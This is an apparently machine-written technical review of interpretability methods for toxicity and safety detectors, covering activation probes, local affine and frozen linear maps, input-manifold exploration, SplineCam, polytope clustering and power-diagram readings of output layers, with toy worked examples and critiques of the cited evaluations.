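*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the model that answers a prompt to judge whether the prompt is toxic. Safety-trained models tend to refuse toxic prompts, but they sometimes answer them or refuse harmless ones, so refusal is an unreliable signal. The method instead uses information from inside the model. The paper also points out that leading detectors catch few toxic prompts when the cut-off is set to flag very few harmless ones, a weakness that a high ROC-AUC can hide.

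*Redefining Experts* (2025) compared signals from single neurons with signals from whole layers, using Jigsaw and ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset. The layer-wise signals were more robust. This supports summarising a whole layer, as the spline features do, but the paper didn't test the seven spline features themselves.

Sim and Park (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Geometry-Lite*. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, on seven sets of safe and unsafe prompts. Unsafe prompts are requests for something harmful, a category that overlaps with toxicity but isn't the same. They kept related prompts together when splitting the data.

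Their method is also geometric, but in a different sense. The spline features measure distances to the boundaries of the model's own units, which exist before anyone has labelled a text. Sim and Park measure how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary that they fit to labelled examples. One of their three measures uses the average vectors $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}}$ of the two classes in a layer. For a prompt whose last token has the vector $\mathbf{h}$, the margin is

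$$m = \lVert\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}\rVert.$$

If the safe average is (0, 0) and the unsafe average is (4, 0), a prompt at (1, 0) is 3 from the unsafe average and 1 from the safe one. Its margin is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive because the prompt is closer to the safe average. The second measure uses the prompt's nearest neighbours in each class, and the third uses an ordinary linear classifier. Each of the three measures gives one number per layer, and Sim and Park reduce each series to 13 features, such as its final value and how often it is on the unsafe side. A logistic regression combines the resulting 39 features.

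Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Refusal-style probe | 90.7% |
| Class-average direction in every layer | 91.1% |
| Linear probe on the best single layer | 94.1% |
| Neural network trained on the changes between layers | 94.5% |
| Linear probes on all layers, combined | 95.4% |
| Geometry-Lite | 95.5% |

Combining all layers improved on the best single layer by only about 1.4 points, and the compact summary did no better than combining the linear scores. Model size also mattered little. With Geometry-Lite, the smallest Llama model reached 94.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model reached 96.4%.

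The differences were larger at strict cut-offs. With a cut-off that flags 3% of safe prompts, Geometry-Lite caught about eight more of every 100 unsafe prompts than the best single-layer probe. With one that flags 5%, it caught about six more. Balestriero and colleagues report their detection results as ROC-AUC, which doesn't show how many toxic texts their detector would catch at such cut-offs.

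Sim and Park also compared the methods on three harder benchmarks, chosen in advance, with prompts from real users and labels from human raters. Every method lost roughly 7 points. Geometry-Lite fell to 88.3%, the combined linear probes to 88.6% and the best single-layer probe to 86.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 99.18% on Omni-Toxic because the tasks differ. But the methods Sim and Park tested have access to the full vectors and to labels in every layer, so the much higher score from seven label-free summaries per layer suggests an easier test rather than a better detector.

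Pooling seven benchmarks could again let a detector rely on a prompt's source if some benchmarks contain a larger share of unsafe prompts than others. Sim and Park therefore also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. They cite an evaluation by Fomin in which activation-based detectors lost considerable accuracy on datasets left out of training. In their own test, the fitted linear boundaries separated safe and unsafe prompts more sharply on the training mixture, but the class averages separated them more reliably on the hard benchmarks when those were left out of training.

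That finding suggests an easy addition to the sixth control. Besides fitting the logistic regression, one can score each text by whether its 224 standardised features are closer to the toxic or the harmless average. This simpler detector will probably do worse on Omni-Toxic. If it does better on an unseen dataset, the logistic regression has fitted peculiarities of the mixture.

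## Explaining one decision from the local affine map

The local map of a piecewise affine detector gives a partial explanation of why it flagged a particular comment, which good results on a test set don't provide. This partial explanation is exact because, within a region, the score is a sum with one term for each input.

### Splitting a score into contributions

The four-step procedure from the feedforward section gives the local map, which in a detector with a single score consists of a row of numbers $A$ and an offset $b$. Multiplying each input by its entry in $A$ then splits the score:

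$$f(\mathbf{x}) = A_1x_1 + A_2x_2 + \cdots + A_dx_d + b.$$

Suppose the toy layer is a detector, where $x$ is the number of insulting words in a comment and $y$ is the number of times "you" occurs. For a comment with two insults and one "you", the nearest boundary is the line $x = y$. A comment with one insult and two "you"s lies just across it.

| Comment | Local map | From insults | From "you" | Offset | Score |
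|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $3x + y - 2$ | 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | $2x + 2y - 2$ | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The insults get most of the credit in the first comment, and "you" gets most of it in the second. At (1.5, 1.5), which is on the boundary, both maps give a score of 4, but one divides it into 4.5, 1.5 and −2, and the other into 3, 3 and −2. The explanation of a piecewise affine score therefore changes abruptly at every boundary, even though the score itself is continuous.

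In deeper ReLU networks, every layer's biases contribute to the offset, so one can trace it to particular units but not to any word. In the toy detector, the offset comes entirely from unit 2, whose bias of −1 is multiplied by an output weight of 2.

In most text classifiers, the inputs are coordinates of token vectors, and a single coordinate is rarely interpretable. Adding up the terms for all of a token's coordinates gives one number per token. For example, if a ReLU network scores the average of $T$ token vectors, token $t$ contributes $A\cdot\mathbf{x}_t/T$, and these contributions plus the offset equal the score exactly.

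The split depends on which input is treated as zero. Suppose the average comment has 0.5 insults and one "you". Measured from that average, the comment (2, 1) still scores 5, with 4.5 from its insults and 0.5 from the offset. "You" no longer contributes because the comment contains it as often as the average comment does. A word count of zero means that the word is absent, but a token vector of zero usually corresponds to no word, so the average is often a more sensible reference point for token vectors.

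The linear toxicity detector in the previous section is a special case because its score, before the final conversion to a probability, is affine in the 224 spline features. The same formula therefore applies to every text, and each feature's contribution is exact. But the features are quantities such as the minimum fraction in layer 14, so assigning credit to words requires going back through the language model that produced them.

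### A linear map for a whole language model

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) obtains a linear map for Llama-type models, even though they have no regions with affine maps. Most of the nonlinear steps in these models multiply a vector by a factor that depends on the text. Normalisation divides the vector by its size, attention multiplies the values by attention weights, and a gated unit multiplies its two branches. Golden runs the model on one text, records these factors and holds them constant. The remaining computation is linear in the token vectors.

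For a single vector `x`, the changes look roughly like this in PyTorch:

```
normed = x / x.pow(2).mean().sqrt().detach()
units  = silu(W @ normed).detach() * (P @ normed)
mixed  = softmax(scores).detach() @ values
```

The `detach` calls don't change the model's output. They only make automatic differentiation treat the detached numbers as constants. Differentiating the final vector $\mathbf{y}$ then gives one matrix $J_i$ per token, with

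$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i J_i\,\mathbf{x}_i.$$

There is no offset because the method requires linear layers without biases.

Golden tested this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest of them Qwen 3 14B. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error of the reconstruction was below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), tested models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks with higher precision, so it is probably just rounding. The ordinary derivative, with nothing held constant, gave a reconstruction far from the output.

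Golden interpreted the matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into paired input and output directions, ordered by strength. The main example was "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The strongest output directions were close to the tokens "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", but also other tokens with no clear connection to the sentence.

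A few pairs of singular vectors accounted for most of each matrix. The earlier version measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2, so a matrix with these values acts almost like a single pair. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer fell steadily with depth, and the directions matched readable words only in the later layers.

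Golden also applied maps computed from one text while the model processed another. A matrix computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied in the middle of Qwen 3 8B, made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The earlier version describes these as pilot results and shows one example for each of three models. They suggest that the map carries content that can influence another text, but they do not show that it explains the original prediction.

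Golden proposes searching the strongest directions for toxic content but reports no such test. Applying the method to a toxicity classifier would be simple if the classifier multiplies the final vector by a row of weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} = \sum_i (J_i^\top\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{x}_i.$$

Each term is one token's contribution, and a single backward pass computes all of them. Computing the full matrices is slower and takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B.

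The start marker dominates the singular values that Golden plots. If it also dominates the contributions to a toxicity score, the explanation will attribute much of the score to a token that occurs in every text. That part would act like an offset that no word accounts for.

### What freezing leaves out

The tiny reconstruction error can't show that Golden's matrices are the right ones. For any function, the matrix $\mathbf{y}\mathbf{x}^\top/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$ reproduces the output $\mathbf{y}$ at the input $\mathbf{x}$ exactly, but it contains no information about how the function works. Golden's matrices are better than this because they come from the model's own weights.

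Several different matrices pass the same test. The SwiGLU unit from the section on gated activations, with gate $x - y$ and value $x + y$, outputs 2.19 at (2, 1). Holding the switched gate constant and letting the value vary, as Golden does for SwiGLU in the earlier version, gives one matrix that reproduces this output. Holding the value and the sigmoid constant and letting the gate vary gives another. The ordinary derivative also reproduces the output with an added offset.

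| Linear description at (2, 1) | From $x$ | From $y$ | Offset | Predicted effect of raising $y$ by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate held constant | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Value and sigmoid held constant | 4.39 | −2.19 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Ordinary derivative | 7.03 | −2.05 | −2.78 | −0.21 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 2.19, but the sign of $y$'s contribution differs between them. Raising $y$ by 0.1 actually lowers the output by 0.21. Holding the gate constant gives the exact total but the wrong sign for the effect of changing $y$, because in this unit $y$ acts mainly by closing the gate.

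Holding attention constant has a similar drawback. Suppose a head assigns weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the words in "Nobody likes you", and their values would add 0, −4 and 0 to a toxicity score at full weight. The head contributes −0.4, all of it from "likes". If we delete "Nobody" and ignore the change in position, the other two weights become 0.5 each and the head contributes −2. "Nobody" had therefore raised the score by 1.6 by reducing the weight on "likes", but the frozen map gives it a contribution of zero.

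So freezing hides part of the computation, and for negation, quotation and irony it may hide the part that matters most. Given the attention weights and gates, the frozen map still shows exactly which token vectors the score came from. It doesn't show why the weights and gates had those values or what score a different wording would have produced.

Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear and states that it fails in the neighbourhood of the input. In the earlier version of the paper, Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are separate tokens and never fill the space between them. But because tokens are separate, any edit to a text moves at least one vector by a whole token, so a map guaranteed to hold only at the original text may not hold for any edited text.

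### Inputs with the same output

A contribution shows where a score came from. In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) instead try to find other inputs that would have received the same score, using the derivative of the whole model. Their method does not need piecewise affine regions.

If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian), a small step $\mathbf{v}$ in the input changes the output by about $J\mathbf{v}$. The squared size of that change is $\mathbf{v}^\top J^\top J\,\mathbf{v}$, so the matrix

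$$G = J^\top J$$

measures input steps by their effect on the output. Geometers call it the pullback of the output metric. Its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which the output doesn't change, to a first approximation.

The toy detector has $J = (3, 1)$ at (2, 1), which gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 10 and 0. The zero direction is (−1, 3), so a third of an insult is worth one "you". Following it from (2, 1) traces the line $3x + y = 7$, on which every point scores 5. At (1.75, 1.75) the line meets the boundary $x = y$ and bends, continuing as $x + y = 3.5$. The set of inputs with a score of 5 is therefore a bent line, and an explanation that used only the first local map would miss the bend.

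Benfenati and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. SiMEC repeatedly picks a random direction with a zero eigenvalue and takes a step of length $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue. SiMExp picks a direction with a nonzero eigenvalue and steps twice as far, to leave the set. In the toy detector, one SiMEC step can go from (2, 1) to (1.9, 1.3), which still scores 5. Two more steps go past the bend and end at (1.7, 1.9), which scores 5.2. One SiMExp step can go from (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.8), which scores 3.

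Most of these equal-score inputs aren't texts. A detector with one score and ten tokens of 768 coordinates each has 7,680 input directions, and at least 7,679 of them are zero directions. Nearly every random step keeps the score but ends at vectors that belong to no word. Benfenati and colleagues therefore convert the altered vectors back into words with a second BERT model that fills in missing words. The theory guarantees an equal score only for the vectors, not for the resulting sentences.

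The text experiment ran both algorithms for 1,000 steps on each of eight hateful sentences written by ChatGPT, using a BERT model trained to detect hate speech. The altered tokens supplied replacement words. For the rewritten sentences, the probability of the original class tended to fall with SiMExp and stayed roughly constant with SiMEC, although some SiMEC sentences still changed class.

This is the expected pattern, but eight sentences is a very small sample, and the text experiment had no control with random word replacements. The method is also slow. On an A100 graphics processor, 1,000 steps took almost two hours per sentence on average. Each step computes the eigenvectors of a large matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix size.

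### Comparing importance scores with human judgement

Benfenati and colleagues also use $G$ to rank words by each token's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the output can respond to a small change in that token's vector. In one sentence that BERT classified as offensive, the tokens with the highest values included "politicians", "corrupt" and a fragment of "deceitful".

They compared the rankings with HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that supported their decisions. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of importance scores are proportional.

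| Method | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.707 | 0.302 |
| Relevancy, which combines attention and gradients | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers | 0.583 | 0.318 |

They conclude that their method is more effective. The figures support this conclusion against Attention Rollout but hardly against Relevancy. If the averages cover the 1,924 test sentences, each has a sampling error of about 0.007, which is as large as the difference between the top two methods.

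A baseline that gives every word the same importance would help to interpret these numbers. This baseline would reach a similarity of 0.5 if annotators marked a quarter of the words in a sentence, and 0.71 if they marked half.

Agreement with annotators is also the wrong measure if the aim is to explain the detector. Suppose a detector flags a comment because it mentions a religious group, but the annotators marked the insult next to that mention. An explanation that correctly named the group would get a lower similarity to the annotations than one that wrongly named the insult.

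### Drawing the decision boundary exactly

The decision boundary of a piecewise affine network bends where it passes from one region to another (see the feedforward section). The SplineCam algorithm (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes this boundary exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three chosen inputs.

SplineCam starts with a polygon in that plane and cuts it along the boundaries of the first layer's units. It then uses the local map in each piece to find where the next layer's units cut that piece, as in the second-layer example for the toy layer. It repeats this step for each layer up to the output unit, whose lines form the decision boundary.

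The method can handle fairly large networks. For a network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, it found 1,000 regions in about seven minutes. In larger networks such as VGG16, Humayun and colleagues replaced a step that takes maxima with one that takes averages, so the drawings are exact for a slightly modified network.

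People can also inspect examples from the boundary. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, images from the boundary between tops and trousers looked like a mixture of the two. In a digit classifier, some images from the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place. For a text detector, boundary points are blends of text vectors, which nobody can read, but one can still list the real texts closest to the boundary.

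SplineCam requires piecewise affine activations, which excludes softmax attention and SwiGLU. It would work for a small ReLU classifier whose inputs are text vectors already computed by a language model, but it would not explain the language model. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves slices with more than two dimensions to future work.

A slice can also make a text look farther from the decision boundary than it is, because the nearest point on the boundary usually lies outside the plane. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary typically appears about 45 times as far away in a randomly oriented plane as it is in the full space. A plane through a toxic text and a harmless one isn't random, so the effect may be smaller there, but the distance in the drawing is still an upper limit on the true distance.

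### How far a local explanation reaches

A local map is more useful when the text is far from region boundaries, because it then covers more of the possible changes to the text. Fahradyan and colleagues found that massive activations move inputs away from these boundaries (see the feedforward section). They mainly study adversarial robustness, a network's ability to keep its prediction when someone searches for a small input change that would alter it.

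They followed several networks through training, including image classifiers, a small GPT and the Pythia language models. Massive activations grew, the number of boundaries near the data fell, and robustness to attack improved at about the same time. The attacks on the language models changed the token vectors rather than the words. In Pythia 1.4B these changes came relatively early in training, which they suggest may be due to the much larger dataset.

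In the zeroing experiment from the feedforward section, robustness fell as well. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack:

| Model | Unchanged model | Largest activations zeroed | Same number of random activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

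The models' loss of ordinary accuracy also complicates this result. Even the intact Pythia 160M kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack. An attack looks for the worst direction, so an average small change would alter far fewer predictions, but for this model a local explanation clearly can't be relied on far from the input it explains.

Fahradyan and colleagues also prove that a large enough activation keeps a ball of inputs free of boundaries in every layer. Inside such a ball, one local map would explain every input exactly. But the required activation size grows very quickly with depth. If each layer's matrix can at most double the distance between two inputs after the residual addition, the formula for layer 32 contains a factor of $2^{31}$, or about two billion. The proof leaves out attention and normalisation, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not that real texts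 have such balls around them.

It also matters where the remaining boundaries lie. In a small digit classifier, different classes had massive activations in different coordinates, and Fahradyan and colleagues argue that boundaries collect in the space between the classes. If toxicity detectors behave the same way, local explanations will be least stable for borderline comments, the ones a moderator is most likely to want explained.

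Massive activations can also distort the contributions. In many language models they have nearly the same value in every text, so they act like fixed biases. Such a coordinate may receive a large share of the score without distinguishing one comment from another. Measuring contributions from the average input, as in the toy example, moves that share into the offset. It would move less in the digit classifier, because the large values there depended on the class.

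### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the detector actually does. To test this, one can use the explanation to predict how the score will change, edit the input and compare. For the toy comment (2, 1), the local map $3x + y - 2$ gives:

| Edit | New input | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "you" | (2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
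| Delete one insult | (1, 1) | −3 | −3 |
| Delete both insults | (0, 1) | −6 | −5 |
| Replace one insult with "you" | (1, 2) | −2 | −1 |

The first two predictions are exact because those edits stay within the region. The other two edits cross its boundary, and the map overestimates the change.

A deletion test on a real detector would remove the three tokens with the largest contributions from each of several hundred flagged comments and record how far the score falls. For comparison, it would remove three random tokens from each original comment, as Fahradyan and colleagues did with activations. If the falls are similar, the explanation does not identify the words that matter. Deletion can also leave ungrammatical text, which may itself affect the score. Repeating the test with neutral replacement words would show whether the result depends on the kind of edit.

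One way to test the map is to change one token's vector by 1% and compare the predicted and actual changes in the score. In a ReLU classifier, the two should agree up to rounding until the vector reaches a boundary, so any earlier disagreement points to a mistake in the code. A frozen map can predict the wrong change at any distance, as it did for the gated unit when $y$ rose by 0.1. Reports should therefore include the share of tokens for which the frozen map predicts the sign of the change correctly, alongside the reconstruction error.

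**Plain gradients.** In a ReLU classifier, $A$ is the gradient, so the contributions are the gradient multiplied by the input, a standard attribution that can be computed without the theory of regions. The geometry adds the offset and the distance over which the formula holds, but it doesn't change the ranking of the words. For a language model with frozen parts, the contributions from $A$ can rank the words differently from the gradient multiplied by the input. The texts where the two rankings differ most are the best ones for a deletion test, since at most one ranking can have the right word at the top.

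## Reading regions and clusters as concepts

A local map shows how much each token contributed to a score, but not whether the detector treated a comment as a threat, an insult or a quotation. Researchers have tried to find such concepts in the geometry by grouping activation patterns, by dividing the model's final space into one cell per word, and by making attention gather tokens around a few important words. People can find a theme in almost any group of texts, so each approach needs a comparison with groups that have no real theme.

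### Groups of activation patterns

Black and colleagues proposed the polytope lens because single units often respond to unrelated things. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one unit responded to both dog noses and metal poles. They suggest assigning meaning to groups of neighbouring regions, or polytopes, instead, since such regions usually apply similar maps.

For text, the procedure has four steps:

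1. Run the model on many texts. For each token, record the activation pattern of a chosen layer and all later ones, which Black and colleagues call the token's spline code.
2. Count the units in which two codes differ. This count is their Hamming distance.
3. Group the codes with a clustering algorithm.
4. Read the texts in each group and look for a shared meaning.

Black and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, using a sample of the Pile. One group in the early layers contained "http" and "https". Groups in later layers contained words for patients in medical trials or for spans of time. When they clustered the activations directly, they judged that most groups had a single meaning.

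They report no chance baseline for these judgements. One group consists of decimal points in numbers, which sorting tokens by spelling could also produce. In another, at least three of the printed examples come from the same stretch of film dialogue. A fair baseline would therefore be to group tokens by spelling and source document and ask readers to name those groups too.

They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small, using a method that splits activations into non-negative parts. Most of these directions appeared to have a single meaning too, which makes the regions seem less necessary.

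The polytope lens also predicts that boundaries should be denser between vectors with different meanings. To test this, Black and colleagues measured density by dividing the Hamming distance between two vectors' codes by the Euclidean distance between the vectors. In the toy layer from the feedforward section, the codes for (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ in one unit and the points are 1.41 apart, so the density is 0.71. The codes for (2, 1) and (−1, 0) differ in both units, but the points are 3.16 apart, so the density is only 0.63.

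In InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. The difference did not appear in an untrained network.

The untrained network is a good control, but angles could still explain part of the difference. If all boundaries pass through the origin in evenly spread directions, the density of boundaries between two vectors of equal length is 11% higher when they are at right angles than when they nearly coincide. This is because the number of boundaries between them grows in proportion to the angle, while the straight-line distance grows more slowly. Training probably increases the angles between classes, so comparing pairs with similar angles would be a better test. The density test also used only images, so it is not direct evidence about text.

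Black and colleagues also lengthened and shortened vectors in InceptionV1, expecting the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense, but this was only partly true. The boundaries were densest about halfway to the origin, even for random vectors, while many class changes occurred at large lengths, where there were few boundaries.

They write that they are "not sure" the gains justify the added complexity, and they leave open how to handle attention. Smooth activations blur the boundaries between regions. Clustering also puts each token in at most one group, which is a poor fit for comments that are both threats and insults.

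### One cell per word

A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If token $j$ has weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and bias $b_j$, its score for the final vector $\mathbf{z}$ is $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_j$. Ma and Wolfinger show that choosing the highest score divides the space of final vectors into a power diagram, also called a Laguerre-Voronoi diagram, with centres and weights

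$$\mathbf{c}_j = \tfrac12\mathbf{w}_j, \qquad \nu_j = b_j + \tfrac14\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert^2.$$

Expanding the square confirms this, as it did for feedforward regions:

$$\lVert\mathbf{z} - \tfrac12\mathbf{w}_j\rVert^2 - \bigl(b_j + \tfrac14\lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert^2\bigr) = \lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 - (\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_j).$$

The token with the highest score therefore has the smallest left-hand side. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell, such as the set of final vectors for which "dog" scores highest. A category such as "pet" is a union of cells.

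Each cell is named after a word in the vocabulary. The algebra produces cells for any output matrix, trained or untrained, so their existence is not evidence that they have a meaning.

For a toxicity classifier, the names are the classes. Take a head with two classes, where "toxic" has weights (4, 0) and bias −2, and "harmless" has weights (0, 2) and bias 0. At $\mathbf{z} = (2, 1)$:

| Class | Centre | Weight | Score | Squared distance minus weight |
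|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two scores are equal where $4x - 2 = 2y$, which is a single straight line. In general, the boundary is the hyperplane

$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{toxic}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{harmless}})\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_{\text{toxic}} - b_{\text{harmless}} = 0.$$

A two-class head therefore has only two cells. Every comment that the detector classifies as toxic is in the same cell, whether it is a threat or an insult, and the power diagram gives no more information than an ordinary linear boundary. A detector with a separate yes-or-no score for each of Jigsaw's six labels has six hyperplanes and up to 64 cells, but these cells only represent combinations of labels that people supplied.

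### Reading intermediate vectors

Ma and Wolfinger extend the names to earlier layers with a method called Geometric Lens:

1. Run the model normally and save one token's vector at the layer of interest.
2. Pass this vector through the remaining layers alone. In every head, the token gives itself an attention weight of 1 and all other tokens 0.
3. Take the word with the highest score at the output.

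They compare it with two existing methods. Logit Lens skips the remaining layers and applies the output layer directly. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a different prompt and takes the model's continuation.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", Patchscopes returned "Paris" as early as layer 6 of 32 in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The other two methods did so around layer 24 or 25. Geometric Lens first returned "Paris" without a leading space, in layers 20 to 25, and then the version with the space that the sentence needs. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model retrieves the fact before it determines the grammatical form. This is plausible, but the evidence for the switch comes from a single prompt.

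Geometric Lens describes the returned word as the label of the region that contains the vector, but a region need not have a single label. In the toy layer, (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) both lie in the on/on region, but their outputs are 5 and 1.5. If the layer flags outputs above 2, it flags only the first. Geometric Lens therefore labels individual vectors, and it would return the same words without any theory of regions.

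Their main test uses misleading prompts. One describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. Models usually answer Marseille or Lyon. Ma and Wolfinger prepared 100 facts each about Paris, London and Berlin, and took the word that each lens returned at layer 20 as the answer. Averaged over the three cities, the shares of correct answers were:

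| Model | Normal output | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

Geometric Lens has the highest average for every model, but the test has a serious gap. All prompts about a city have the same correct answer, which in the published examples is the capital of the country whose other cities the prompt mentions. A lens that returned "Paris" after any mention of Marseille and Lyon would score 100% on the Paris set without using the mention of the Louvre. Replacing the Louvre with a landmark in Toulouse would expose this shortcut.

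The choice of layer 20 came from observations on Phi-2. Layer 20 is near the end of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, but only about halfway through the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Wolfinger also haven't yet tested interventions, so a correct word at layer 20 doesn't show that later layers use it.

With a two-class toxicity head, the lens would return only "toxic" or "harmless" at each layer. This could show at which layer the label stops changing, but cutting off attention also removes any context that later attention heads would have added. In "Nobody likes you", the lost context could include the effect of "Nobody".

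### Words that gather around leaders

Instead of interpreting an existing model, Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2024), in *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis*, designed a small classifier that is readable from the start. It uses hard attention and has no feedforward blocks. In every layer, token $i$ moves towards the token $j$ with the largest product $(A\mathbf{z}_i)\cdot\mathbf{z}_j$:

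$$\mathbf{z}_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbf{z}_i + \alpha\,\mathbf{z}_j}{1 + \alpha}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same in every layer, and $\alpha$ controls the step size. If several tokens tie, the formula uses their average. A token is a leader if, in some layer, its largest product is with itself alone.

For example, let $A$ and $\alpha$ both be 1, and give three words one coordinate each, with positive values for praise:

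| Word | Start | Largest product with | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | itself | 2 |
| film | 0.5 | great | 2 |
| boring | −1 | itself | −1 |

"Great" and "boring" are leaders. The gap between "film" and "great" halves in every layer, so after eight layers it is below 0.01. The average of the three values rises from 0.5 to 1 because the neutral word "film" now counts as praise. Without "great", "film" would be its own leader and stay at 0.5, so the average would be −0.25 and the classification would change to negative.

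Alcalde and colleagues prove that if the starting vectors are distinct and nonzero and $A$ is symmetric and positive definite, every token converges to one of finitely many points. The leaders reach the corners of a convex shape after finitely many layers, and any other limit points lie on its surface. Hard attention can therefore keep praise and criticism apart through any number of layers, whereas *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) gives several results for softmax attention in which all tokens end up at a single point.

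The experiment used 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, each reduced to 128 words. The classifier gave every word a position in a plane, applied eight attention layers, averaged the resulting points and checked which side of a line the average was on. Training determined the word positions, the line and the step size. In one positive review, the labelled leaders were "amazing", "get", "torture" and "time".

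Alcalde and colleagues also counted the leaders farthest from the line in correctly classified test reviews. Ten of the 15 most frequent clearly express an opinion, including "great", "worst" and "awful". The other five are "money", "year", "left", "people" and "found". Being a leader is therefore not enough to show that a word carries sentiment.

The poster and online overview by Alcalde and colleagues give no accuracy figure, but their published code repository contains the accuracy curves from training. The most useful comparison would be with the same classifier without its attention layers. That version would average one learned position per word, and training would still tend to put "great" and "awful" on opposite sides. If it were equally accurate, the clustering would not be needed to classify the reviews.

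The classifier is also very different from a deployed model. It has no feedforward blocks, and it uses two coordinates per word where language models use thousands. It also ignores word order, so it must give "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good" the same score. In large models, the matrix that corresponds to $A$ usually has low rank, so the theorem's condition fails.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary attention also favours emotional words. The 2020 paper *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* examined a trained sentiment model. All the model's heads seemed to give strongly emotional words more attention than chance would predict. One head gave very negative words 24% of its attention, compared with an average of about 15% for the others. But this doesn't show that the extra attention changed the model's predictions.

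### Patterns that random words also produce

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent categories as polytopes in a model's output space. These polytopes are convex shapes whose corners stand for concepts such as "mammal" and "bird", so they differ from the regions of the polytope lens. The researchers also report that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower concept, such as "mammal". They tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

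Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that meaningless categories produce the same patterns. They reran the published code with five categories of unrelated objects and again found polytopes and right angles. An untrained output matrix gave similar results. The directions for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.

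The cause is partly a preparatory step called whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. If there are at least as many coordinates as words, whitening can make the words exactly perpendicular. Suppose three words then have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a category's vector is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The step from the average to the first word is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with the average is

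$$\tfrac29 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac19 = 0.$$

The angle is 90 degrees whether the words are "dog", "cat" and "horse" or "dog", "invoice" and "Tuesday". Golechha and colleagues illustrate their argument with the sum of the vectors, for which this relation fails, but the argument holds if the average is used instead.

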